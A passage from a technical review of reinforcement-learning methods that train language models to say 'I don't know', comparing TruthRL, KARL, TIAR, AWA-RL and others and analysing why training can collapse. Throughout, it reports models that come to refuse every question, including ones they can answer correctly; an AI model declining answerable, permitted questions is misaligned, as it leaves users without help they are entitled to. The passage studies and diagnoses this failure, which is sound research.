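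DPO did much worse in the same tests. On CRAG it gave 50.5 right and 43.7 wrong answers per hundred questions, hardly different from prompting. The training pairs ranked "I don't know" above a wrong answer only if the model had failed a question in all 256 sampled attempts. Few questions probably met that condition, so the model would have been trained on few examples of declining. Rebuilding the pairs from the updated model and training again cut wrong answers to 29.5 after three rounds, but a fourth round raised them to 33.9. GRPO scores new responses throughout training, so its data does not become outdated as the model changes.

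A variant of TruthRL used the same 256-sample test to reward abstention directly. On questions the model had never answered correctly in that test, an abstention earned 1 and any other response earned −1. This improved results with the right-or-wrong reward but made them slightly worse with the ternary reward, where the model answered 21.9% of questions wrongly instead of 19.4% and answered fewer correctly. Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to the fixed labels, which describe the model as it was before training.

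### The grader

Every reward depends on a grader that can distinguish correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Abstentions are easy to detect because the prompt specifies the phrase and where to put it. Logic puzzles and multiple-choice questions are also easy to grade, since a program can compare the final answer with the stored one. Factual questions are harder because string matching rejects valid answers worded differently from the reference, though a judge model can accept them. One CRAG question asks how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year, and the judge accepted "0" where the reference is a sentence saying she has never won it.

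The choice of grader makes a large difference in training. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge with a rule-based grader, wrong answers fell to 3.6 per hundred questions, right answers fell to zero, and the model declined the other 96. Declining is sensible if the grader is strict enough. If it rejects half of all valid answers, even a question that the model always gets right earns no reward on average, the same as "I don't know". Wei and colleagues also re-scored the finished models with three judge models, and TruthRL's result on CRAG varied only between 35.6 and 39.7. This is evidence that the measurement is stable, but it doesn't test how training with a different judge would have changed the model.

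A judge model still needs reference answers. The TruthRL prompt tells the judge to treat the reference as always correct, so a correct answer is penalised when the reference is wrong or outdated. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in 6.5 per cent of questions in MMLU, a heavily used benchmark.

### Varying the penalty for errors

Chow's rule implies that developers can set how cautious a model is by choosing the penalty for wrong answers. Wei and colleagues kept this penalty fixed and varied the reward for abstaining. With a reward of −0.5, the Llama model answered 57.7% of questions correctly and 26.9% incorrectly. With 0, the figures were 56.6% and 19.4%, and with +0.5 they were 50.5% and 15.8%. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is best, but this depends on their scoring, which subtracts one point for each error. A reward of +0.5 corresponds to answering only when the model is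 at least 75% confident. This threshold matches a scoring rule that subtracts three points for each error, and under that rule the model trained with +0.5 scores highest.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested the idea more systematically under the name Reinforced Hesitation. They first described the penalty in the prompt to 11 existing models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On school mathematics, the models almost never declined to answer, whether the penalty for an error was 1 point or 100. No model declined any of the 1,273 medical exam questions. The penalty had some effect only on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5 per cent with no stated penalty to 21 per cent at a penalty of 100.

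They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In each puzzle, the model reads statements from five to seven inhabitants and must work out who is a knight and who is a knave. They trained six versions that differed almost only in the error penalty λ, from 0 to 20, and scored each version at every penalty. The rates below are approximate, and some are calculated by subtraction from the reported scores.

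| Training penalty | Right | Wrong | Declined | Best of the three when an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 84% | 16% | almost none | less than 0.5 |
| λ = 1 | 78% | 3% | 20% | 0.5 to 5 |
| λ = 5 | 66% | 0.6% | 33% | more than 5 |

No model beats the others at every error cost, as the theory predicts, but the results did not fully match the theory at the top of the range. The model trained with λ = 20 ended up declining every puzzle, a failure other groups have also seen, and the model trained with λ = 10 did best at an error cost of 20. The paper also gives inconsistent error rates for λ = 10, with wrong answers below 1 per cent in the main text but at 10 to 15 per cent in the caption of an appendix figure.

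About a quarter of the way through training, the λ = 10 model declined to answer 97 per cent of the easy puzzles, but it later returned to declining about 10 per cent. Mohamadi and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had not lost the ability to solve the puzzles. The models with a penalty of up to 5 declined between 60 and 95 per cent of the hard puzzles and 5 to 10 per cent of the easy ones.

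That contrast is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it may seem. The researchers defined difficulty by how many conditions each statement nests, which is visible in the puzzle's text. They also cut responses off at 4,096 tokens and penalised an unfinished response by 1.5λ, more than a wrong answer. Before training, about 90 per cent of responses to hard puzzles reached this limit, against 25 per cent for easy ones. The model may therefore have learned to decline puzzles that take too long, which is useful but different from recognising that it would get them wrong. Average response length did fall, from over 3,000 tokens to between 1,200 and 2,200.

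### Asking again after an abstention

When a model declines a question, its users know that the question needs another attempt. Mohamadi and colleagues tried two ways of using this. In the first, cascading, the most cautious model gets the puzzle first. If it declines, the puzzle passes to the next most cautious model, and so on down to the λ = 0 model, which always answers. Cascading got 88.1 per cent of puzzles right and about 11.5 per cent wrong, with an average of 2.2 attempts per puzzle, compared with about 84 per cent right for the λ = 0 model alone.

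Self-cascading needs only one model. When the model abstains, the system resubmits the question, and random variation in sampling may lead to a solution. With up to 64 attempts, the λ = 1 model solved 92.5 per cent of puzzles, up from 77.5 per cent, and its abstentions fell from 19.5 to 0.5 per cent. Taking a majority vote over 64 responses from the same model raised the share solved only to 79.5 per cent, because most votes on a puzzle the model had declined are still abstentions.

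Mohamadi and colleagues present cascading as much more efficient than self-cascading, because it makes 2.2 attempts where self-cascading needs 16 to 64 for similar accuracy. But this compares an average for cascading with upper limits for self-cascading. The λ = 1 model answers four fifths of the puzzles on its first attempt, so even with a limit of 16 it makes fewer than four attempts on average.

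In self-cascading, re-asking turned 19 abstentions per hundred puzzles into about 15 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so nearly 80 per cent of the new answers were right. At λ = 1 the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, so many of its abstentions were on puzzles it should have attempted, although each one may have been reasonable after a line of reasoning that had gone nowhere.

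### When the model never tries abstaining

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept the error penalty at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining. They used GRPO to train two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on about 8,000 questions from MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" to each question as a fifth option. The table shows right, wrong and declined questions per hundred, and the answering threshold that each reward implies.

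| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Both models followed the incentives. With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, the threshold equals the chance of guessing correctly among four options, so declining can never beat guessing, and neither model declined any questions. Granite, which got 47 per cent of the questions right before training, declined 7 questions when the threshold was below its overall accuracy and 78 when it was just above. A model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would go from answering everything to declining everything at that point. Granite had some ability to tell them apart, since 15 of its 21 remaining answers were right.

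Qwen changed more gradually. At a reward of 0.3 it gave about 22 fewer wrong answers than the untrained model, which had no fifth option for abstaining, but also 19 or 20 fewer right ones. Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards, from about −0.25 to 0.3, reduce errors on multiple-choice questions without severe loss of accuracy. Qwen's results at 0.3 hardly support that, and Granite's contradict it. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

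On Hendrycks Math, a set of difficult problems that require written rather than multiple-choice answers, training with the reward alone produced no abstentions. Before this training, the Granite model declined 0.03 per cent of the time when the prompt allowed it to, so about one in 400 groups of eight responses would contain an abstention. GRPO can only adjust the probability of responses that the model produces, so the reward for declining almost never applied, a problem known as insufficient exploration. Adding an abstention option to multiple-choice questions avoids this, because even a model that is unlikely to abstain will sometimes pick the fifth letter.

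To solve the exploration problem, Jha and colleagues fine-tuned the model on targets that included "I don't know" before the reinforcement learning. One version used this response for a random 30 per cent of the questions, and another used it for the questions that the original model had got wrong. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, both versions declined about two fifths of the mathematics problems, but neither was good at selecting which ones to decline. The version with random labels gave 35 right and 26 wrong answers per hundred problems, whereas the original model would have given about 30 and 31 if it had declined as many at random. The version with labels on wrongly answered questions did worse than random declining, with 21 right and 34 wrong. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the supervised step, after which the model declined about 60 per cent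 of questions and never recovered. The supervised step had also damaged the model's mathematics. Even when a reward of −0.95 reduced abstentions to 5 per cent, the model answered only about a quarter of the problems correctly.

### Rewards that depend on the question

A fixed reward gives every abstention the same credit before the group comparison, whatever the question. *TIAR* (2026) adjusts an abstention's advantage by a multiple of $1 - 2\hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ estimates the probability that the model would answer correctly. This is the negative of $2\hat{p} - 1$, the average reward for answering under the ternary reward. Before weighting, an abstention loses 0.8 on a question that the model gets right 90 per cent of the time and gains 0.8 on one that it gets right 10 per cent of the time. The threshold stays at one half, but the incentives to answer above it and abstain below it are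 stronger. UCPO, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes it, also computes an abstention's advantage dynamically instead of normalising a fixed reward of zero. Both methods address abstention collapse, which Che and colleagues trace to the ternary reward.

### Commercial models

Published tests show how often commercial models decline to answer, but they do not show which rewards produced the behaviour. Wei and colleagues ran two of OpenAI's 2025 models, o3 and GPT-5, on their four test sets. On average, o3 declined fewer than 1 per cent of the questions and GPT-5 about 7 per cent, though they answered similar shares correctly (67 and 65 per cent). A ternary reward could explain why GPT-5 declined more often, but so could preference training or a change in the data.

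Ravikumar credits honesty training at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with measurable improvements in abstention. But he cites an academic paper rather than the companies' system cards, which are the safety and performance reports published with new models. His claim is therefore weak evidence that any of the three companies rewards abstention the way TruthRL does.

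## Why reward training can end in refusing everything

Developers reward abstention so that a model will decline the questions it would get wrong, but sometimes the model ends up declining every question. This happened to Mohamadi and colleagues' model at an error penalty of 20, and to Jha and colleagues' Granite model when an abstention earned 0.3 points. Under Chow's rule, a model should still answer questions it almost always gets right, even when the penalty is harsh. The cause must therefore lie partly in how training works, and several groups studied it in 2026.

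### Groups with no correct answer

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions with the ternary reward. The model quickly began to abstain more often and give fewer correct answers. The paper reports that models trained this way often end up declining every question. To find the cause, the researchers sorted the groups of responses by what they contained. Among the groups that mixed abstentions with answers, the most common kind had no correct answers. This held for both Llama and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on both Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

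In such a group, an abstention always beats the average. If $k$ of the $G$ responses are wrong and the rest are abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of

$$A_{\text{abstain}} = \sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so they do not appear in the formula. With six wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of 1.73, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 100.

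Each of these updates is reasonable on its own, since the model should decline a question it has failed six times out of six. But the same parameters produce the responses to every question, so the update also makes "I don't know" more likely on questions the model can answer. As abstentions spread, fewer groups contain a correct answer, and only those groups make abstaining less likely. Once every response in a group is an abstention, they all earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap.

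### Why the pull toward the original model fades

The usual safeguard against this drift is a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model. Researchers call it the KL term, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the two models' probabilities differ. Che and colleagues prove that this penalty fails in the very cases where it is needed.

They reduce the model's behaviour on a question to a choice between answering and abstaining. Let $v$ be the log-odds of answering, so that the model answers with probability $\sigma(v)$. If its answers are correct with probability $q$, answering earns $m = (1+\lambda)q - \lambda$ on average and abstaining earns 0, so the expected score is $\sigma(v)\,m$. Its slope with respect to $v$ is $\sigma'(v)\,m$, where $\sigma'(v) = \sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$. The slope of the KL term works out to $\sigma'(v)(v - v_0)$, where $v_0$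 is the original model's log-odds. The two forces together are

$$\sigma'(v)\,\big[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big].$$

Both contain the factor $\sigma'(v)$, which approaches zero as the model stops answering. The invented example below sets λ = 1 and β = 0.01 and uses a question that the model gets right 40 per cent of the time. The original model answers it 88 per cent of the time.

| Chance of answering | Factor $\sigma'(v)$ | Push toward abstaining | Pull toward the original model |
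|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.106 | 0.021 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.0050 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0020 | 0.00065 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |

The pull grows relative to the push, but so slowly that the two balance only when the model answers about once in 66 million tries. A question that the model gets right 90 per cent of the time has the same problem in reverse. If the model's chance of answering it has dropped to 0.01 per cent, the reward for answering raises that chance 2,500 times more weakly than it would at 50 per cent.

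In its usual direction, the KL divergence between the trained model and the original gives only a limited penalty for refusing everything. If the original model answers 88 per cent of the time, that penalty is about 2.1β, or 0.02 points in the example. In the reverse direction, the penalty grows without limit as the model approaches refusing everything, and Che and colleagues show that this would keep the answer rate from falling below a level proportional to β. A bonus for varied responses, another common stabiliser, fades just as the usual KL term does.

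### Three conditions for collapse

The fading forces alone do not explain why a model stops answering questions it knows. If each question had its own adjustable log-odds, the known ones would rise and the unknown ones would fall, and Che and colleagues prove that training would settle close to Chow's rule. Their collapse needs three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents it in the systems they analyse:

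1. Answering every question loses points on average, which means that the model's average accuracy is below the answering threshold.
2. The model decides whether to answer from a shared signal of limited range, so it can easily shift the odds for all questions at once but separates easy questions from hard ones only slowly.
3. Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

In the simulations, half the questions have a 90 per cent chance of a correct answer and the other half 20 per cent. With the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, set to 4.5, answering an easy question earns 0.45 points on average and answering a hard one loses 3.4. Because the parameters are shared, learning to refuse the hard questions also makes the model less likely to answer the easy ones. When the signal separated the two kinds well, the best policy would have answered 47 per cent of the questions,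 but the trained model answered none. With λ = 1, the average accuracy of 55 per cent is above the 50 per cent needed for answering to earn points on average, and the model did not end up refusing everything.

A developer who tracked the reward but not the coverage would see steady improvement as the model stopped answering questions. Answering every question in this mixture loses an average of about 1.5 points per question, while refusing them all scores zero, so the average reward rises toward zero as the model refuses more. Che and colleagues prove that the gap to zero shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time.

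In the theory, a model that refuses every question still slowly learns to separate the easy ones from the hard ones, and it can start answering again. The time this takes grows exponentially with the amount of separation it needs.

The version of the proof that covers whole responses, rather than a single choice, assumes that separate parameters produce the answers and the refusals, and that one parameter shifts the odds of answering for every prompt. Ordinary transformers, the networks behind current language models, meet neither assumption. The proof also leaves out some standard parts of the training algorithm, such as clipping. For real language models, the evidence therefore comes from experiments.

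### How normalisation erases the penalty

Most of the theory above describes plain reward gradients. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and when the model rarely answers, this division cancels the effect of the penalty size the developer chose.

Take a group of eight with one wrong answer and seven abstentions. The rewards are −λ and seven zeros, so the mean is −λ/8 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}\,\lambda/8$. The wrong answer's advantage is

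$$\frac{-\lambda + \lambda/8}{\sqrt{7}\,\lambda/8} = -\sqrt{7} \approx -2.65.$$

The penalty λ cancels out of this calculation. If the single answer is correct instead, the same calculation gives $+\sqrt{7}$. For a question that the model gets right with probability $q$, the average advantage of a single answer is therefore $(2q-1)\sqrt{7}$, which changes sign at $q = 1/2$. A developer who sets λ = 4.5 wants the model to answer only when its confidence is above 82 per cent, but in these groups it learns to answer whenever its confidence is above 50 per cent.

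Suppose the model is right 70 per cent of the time on a question. With a wrong-answer penalty of λ = 4.5, answering loses 0.65 points on average. While the model answers often, each group of responses to the question contains several answers, so the penalty still counts and training pushes the answer rate down. Once a group seldom has more than one answer, training pushes the rate back up. Che and colleagues calculate that the rate settles near one over the group size, so the number of responses per question determines how often the model answers, and the penalty hardly matters.

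With a penalty of λ = 1, the designed threshold is already one half, so the effect changes nothing. This may be why the effect did not appear in TruthRL, which used that penalty.

When the model rarely answers, most groups contain only abstentions. If it answers one time in a thousand, 99.2 per cent of groups of eight contain no answers. A common technique, from a method called DAPO, is to discard groups whose responses all receive the same reward and sample new ones. Che and colleagues prove that this does not change the average reward-driven drift per generated response. Each update uses far more responses, and the collapse happens after the same amount of generation.

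### Silenced questions in real models

To test the mechanism on language models, Che and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, mixed so that answering everything would lose points. They forced the first token to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could read the probability of answering directly. They chose an update rule that subtracts an average but does not divide by the standard deviation, so normalisation could not have caused the collapse.

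The researchers followed 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well. Within ten updates, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When forced to answer, the model still got 94 to 97 per cent right, so it had kept the knowledge but learned not to answer.

A control run suggests that the reward signal from the hard questions causes the model to collapse into refusing everything. When the researchers removed that signal and kept everything else the same, including the KL term and the random choices, the median probability of answering the 500 questions stayed at 1.000. At the end of training, the reward gradient was 0 in the collapsed model and 108 in the control at the same step. The gradient of the KL term in the collapsed model was also almost zero.

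In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 partly recovered from refusing almost everything. Before training, it already declined about half of the questions it could answer. Its probability of answering collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps before the model began answering again. By the end, the probability had recovered fully for the median question, but the average was only 0.65. A developer who trains for a few hundred steps would stop long before this recovery.

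These experiments use an ordinary transformer, which the theorem for whole responses does not cover, but they are artificial in other ways. All the models come from one family, the researchers built the question mixture to satisfy the first condition, and the model must choose one symbol, which is simpler than wording its own refusal after reasoning.

### The break-even penalty

A harsh penalty can also cause collapse without hard questions dragging down easy ones, as Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, explain. By Chow's rule, a model with an overall accuracy of $p$ scores the same by answering everything as by abstaining when the penalty is

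$$\lambda^* = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This break-even penalty marks the same threshold as the first of Che and colleagues' conditions. Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether this threshold, calculated before training, predicts where a run ends. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, because dividing would move the threshold.

On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct got 70.1 per cent of the training problems right before reinforcement learning, which gives a break-even penalty of 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. At a penalty of roughly 9, about four times break-even, both runs collapsed to answering at most 3 per cent of the held-out problems. In the only run at about 2.9, or 1.25 times break-even, the model kept answering.

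One plausible explanation for why the model keeps answering at penalties slightly above break-even is that training improves its mathematics, which raises the break-even penalty. For answering to be worthwhile at a penalty of 2.9, its accuracy has to rise from 70 to about 75 per cent before abstentions crowd out the answers it learns from. At a penalty of 9, it would have to reach 90 per cent. Bottman and Oblomkov call this competition between improvement and abstention a race.

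They tested the idea more directly on logic problems where the safe reward went to an unproven claim rather than to "I don't know". They ran nine pairs of runs on the losing side of the break-even point. In one run of each pair, a checker rewarded only valid work. The other run received random rewards with the same average at the start, but improving did not increase them. Five of the nine checked runs survived and two ended undecided, while all nine runs with random rewards collapsed. The researchers ran no such control for abstention, so the race is an inference in that case.

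The break-even rule also fits some earlier results. When abstaining earned 0.3 points, Jha and colleagues' Granite model was below the accuracy threshold and collapsed, while their Qwen model was slightly above it and did not. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that a race could also explain why Mohamadi and colleagues' model recovered from heavy abstention at λ = 10 but not at λ = 20.

If a model has to become more accurate before answering is worth the risk of a penalty, it makes sense to start with a lenient reward and tighten it later. Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on the harder version of their logic problems. Three runs trained under the strict reward from the start fell to between 4 and 15 per cent honest verdicts and ended between 20 and 47 per cent. Three runs that started from a more accurate model, first trained under a lenient reward, never fell below 67 per cent under the same strict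 reward.

### KARL's boundary-aware reward

KARL follows a similar order, with a reward that depends on the group of responses to each question. If at least one response is correct, a correct answer gets 1, and both wrong answers and abstentions get −1. If none is correct, an abstention gets 1 and a wrong answer gets −1. REIN uses the same one-success test of knowledge.

Training has two stages. In the first, part of the data uses an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, under which a group with no correct answer gives no update. The rest uses the boundary-aware reward so that the model doesn't stop abstaining. In the second stage, all the data uses the boundary-aware reward, which turns persistent errors into abstentions.

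The table shows Gao and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, per hundred questions from Natural Questions.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows abstaining | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 |
| GRPO, right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0 |
| GRPO, ternary reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 |

KARL gave about 8 more right answers than the ternary reward and 5 more wrong ones, so it scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 1.5 points. The tradeoff was better on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions outside the training data, where KARL gave about 19 more right answers and 5.5 more wrong ones. Gao and colleagues say that KARL preserves accuracy, which is true compared with the prompted model. But training with the right-or-wrong reward produced 56 right answers, so KARL's second stage still lost many answers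 the model could have learned to give.

The ternary reward did not cause total collapse in this comparison, but it came close with Qwen2.5-7B, which declined 83 per cent of questions and answered only 12 per cent correctly.

### TIAR and UCPO

*TIAR* adjusts an abstention's advantage by $1 - 2\hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of correct answers among the attempts in a group. For example, a group of eight responses with one correct answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions has $\hat{p} = 0.25$. Using $1 - 2\hat{p}$ as the reward for abstaining instead would also change the advantages of the attempted answers, because all the responses in the group share one mean and one standard deviation.

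| | Correct answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary reward | +1.89 | +0.38 | −1.13 |
| Abstention reward of 0.5 | +1.26 | +0.63 | −1.26 |
| TIAR | +1.89 | +0.88 | −1.13 |

A direct reward for abstention cuts the advantage of the rare correct answer by a third. TIAR instead adds $1 - 2\hat{p}$ to the advantages of abstentions after normalisation, so the advantages of answers don't change. In a test, accuracy was 0.76 points lower with the direct reward than with the ternary reward.

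The measured gains from TIAR are small. After 20 training steps on 656 questions, it beat the ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets in AbstentionBench, which mostly contains questions with missing information, false premises or no known answer. This result comes from a single run and is measured by F1, a score that combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of necessary abstentions the model made. Reducing the strength of the adjustment to 0.3 sharply lowered both F1 and accuracy, which suggests that training was unstable.

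UCPO is the other method that recomputes the advantage of an abstention, and it handles uncertain responses separately from answers. Che and colleagues cite the biased advantages reported in the UCPO paper as a practical sign of the problem they analyse.

### AWA-RL's batch-level correction

AWA-RL works on models that search Wikipedia over several steps before they answer. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) first measured the effect of a fixed reward, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained without preparation, declined 1.7 per cent of questions when abstaining also earned 0, and 99.9 per cent when abstaining earned 0.05. By Chow's rule, a reward of 0.05 should make a model abstain only when its chance of being right is below 5 per cent. Normalisation probably explains the jump, because it gives a difference of 0.05 as much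 effect as a difference of 1 in a group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions.

AWA-RL gives each question its own reward for abstaining. The researchers use an earlier version of the model to estimate the probability $p$ of a correct answer, then set a base reward of $1 - p^{\gamma}$, where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. For a question with $p$ = 0.3, the base reward is 0.7 if γ = 1 and about 0.21 if γ = 0.2, so a lower γ favours answering. At γ = 0.2, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when $p$ is above roughly 25 per cent.

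The batch-level correction then compares the share of abstentions in the current batch with the share the estimates predict. If the estimates predict 20 per cent but the model abstains on 60 per cent, it is halfway from the predicted rate to total refusal, so the reward for abstaining moves halfway from its base value to −1. For the question above, the reward falls from 0.21 to −0.39, which is lower than the reward for a wrong answer. If the model abstains less often than predicted, the correction raises the reward.

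The table gives percentages averaged over three sets of multi-step questions, and the percentages of wrong answers were calculated by subtraction. The prepared model was first trained on 5,000 example searches by a stronger model.

| Starting model | Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared | 0 | 49.3 | 49.0 | 1.7 |
| Unprepared | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | 99.9 |
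| Unprepared | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 45.9 | 29.5 | 24.6 |
| Prepared | 0 | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 |
| Prepared | 0.2 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 |
| Prepared | 0.8 | 42.6 | 13.3 | 44.1 |
| Prepared | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 |

For the prepared model, AWA-RL removed about 16 wrong answers per hundred questions, but also 2 right ones. It gave 4 more right answers than a fixed reward of 0.2 and about as many wrong ones. The fixed reward of 0.8 would still be better where errors do serious harm.

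### Whether adjusting the reward is enough

Che and colleagues regard these methods as patches. They propose training the model to answer every question and state its confidence in each answer, then having the system withhold low-confidence answers after deployment. Because the model cannot abstain during training, it cannot learn to refuse everything.

Their theorems rule out resampling as a fix, though, and show that an entropy bonus and the usual KL term fade. Changing the score or the calculation of advantages, as KARL, TIAR and AWA-RL do, can still help under these theorems. The groups that dominate when a model has nearly stopped answering show most clearly how much each method helps against collapse. The table applies the arithmetic for a group of eight to each method.

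| Method | Lone wrong answer | Lone correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ternary reward, any λ | −√7 | +√7 |
| KARL's boundary-aware reward | −√7 | +√7 |
| TIAR | −√7, and each abstention gains 1 | +√7, and each abstention loses 1 |
| AWA-RL, with the abstention reward pushed below 0 | +√7 | +√7 |

KARL's reward treats these groups the same way the ternary reward does, so its protection has to come from the first stage, which keeps the model answering often enough that such groups stay rare. TIAR strengthens the push both toward answering and toward abstaining, but leaves the threshold between them at one half. Only AWA-RL changes the direction of the push, by rewarding any answer while the model abstains too much. This encourages some bad guesses, and it works only while some groups still contain an answer, because when every response in a group is the same abstention, the advantages are all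 zero and there is nothing to correct.

AWA-RL's prepared model is also evidence that collapse is not inevitable. A fixed reward of 0.8 sets the answering threshold at 80 per cent. The model's accuracy was only 55 per cent, so answering everything earned less than abstaining, yet by the end of training it still answered 56 per cent of questions. It worded its own refusals after a search, whereas Che and colleagues' runs used a forced first symbol, and it may have had a better signal of whether it had found the answer. A longer run could still have ended differently.

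Bottman and Oblomkov advise measuring the model's accuracy and keeping the penalty below break-even, or raising accuracy before raising the penalty. On hard factual questions, this means the penalty has to stay low. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the prompted Llama model got 41 per cent of its attempts on Natural Questions right, so its break-even penalty is about 0.7. Training with a right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy to 56 per cent and the break-even penalty to 1.3. A developer who wants answers only above 90 per cent confidence needs a penalty of 9, about seven times the break-even penalty even after that training.

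## Answering to a stated level of confidence

Training with a single error penalty gives a model a single level of caution. Someone playing a quiz game may want any answer the model is at least 40 per cent sure of, while a pharmacist checking a dose may want nothing below 99 per cent. Mohamadi and colleagues had to train six versions of one model to cover a range of penalties. Other researchers have tried to train one model and adjust its caution afterwards.

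### A confidence instruction in the training data

Cheng and colleagues had ten versions of their training data, one for each cut-off from 0.1 to 1.0 for counting a question as known. They put an instruction in front of every question, such as "Your current knowledge expression confidence level is 0.1". The level is 1.1 minus the cut-off, so the model should be more cautious at lower levels. They added an eleventh version, at level 0, in which every answer is a refusal. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on all eleven versions together and called the method hindsight instruction relabelling.

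Suppose the model got a question right in seven of ten samples. Its target is the refusal sentence at levels 0.1 to 0.3 and an answer at levels 0.4 to 1.0. The level at which the target changes shows how often the model got the question right.

On TriviaQA, with the ten-out-of-ten labels, the model gave 27.4 correct answers and 48.6 correct refusals per hundred questions, a truthful rate of 75.9 per cent. Ordinary supervised tuning on the same labels reached 74.7 per cent. The gain is only about one point, but the model had a higher truthful rate at every cut-off than the model tuned separately for that cut-off, so it could replace all ten separately tuned models.

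On Natural Questions, the same method had the highest truthful rate of any Cheng and colleagues tried, at 72.3 per cent. But they labelled 75.4 per cent of those questions as unknown, so a model that refused every question would have scored higher.

The training data included every level from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the published results cover only these levels, so they do not show what the model would do at 0.25. A level also does not guarantee any particular accuracy, because it only selects which set of labels the model imitates.

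### A threshold in the prompt and in the reward

Kalai and colleagues proposed telling a model how confident it must be to answer and the matching penalty for errors. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) turned this proposal into a training method in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. For each training question, they drew a threshold $t$ at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt with the scoring rule, and used the ternary reward with an error penalty of $t/(1-t)$.

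Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on competition mathematics, but the model declined about as often whatever threshold the prompt gave. It also declined too much at $t = 0$, where guessing carries no penalty. Wu and colleagues attributed both problems to noise from sampling so many thresholds. Mohamadi and colleagues had argued that one model lacks the capacity to handle every error penalty.

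*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a simpler cause, GRPO's division by the standard deviation. As in the abstention trap, this division cancels the size of the penalty in any group with only two different rewards. In the paper's training logs, nearly all groups had one or two distinct rewards, so the size of the penalty rarely affected the update.

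The table shows the advantage of abstaining in two invented groups of eight responses. The model declined twice in each group, and its other six answers were all wrong in one group and all right in the other.

| Calculation of the advantage | Threshold | Six wrong | Six right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by the standard deviation | 0.5 or 0.9 | +1.73 | −1.73 |
| Only the mean subtracted | 0.5 | +0.75 | −0.75 |
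| Only the mean subtracted | 0.9 | +6.75 | −0.75 |
| Mean subtracted, rewards multiplied by $1-t$ | 0.5 | +0.38 | −0.38 |
| Mean subtracted, rewards multiplied by $1-t$ | 0.9 | +0.68 | −0.08 |

Without the division, at a threshold $t$ of 0.9, the push toward abstaining after failures is nine times the push toward answering after successes, as intended. But questions with high thresholds then dominate training, because the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. Multiplying all the rewards by $1-t$ keeps the nine-to-one ratio and limits the size of the updates.

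He et al. multiply by $(1-t)^b$ and raise $b$ from 0 to 1 during training. With $b$ fixed at 0, the model learned early to tell thresholds apart, but its abstention rate swung sharply. With $b$ fixed at 1, it hardly learned to tell them apart. Putting the division back also removed the difference between thresholds, which supports their diagnosis.

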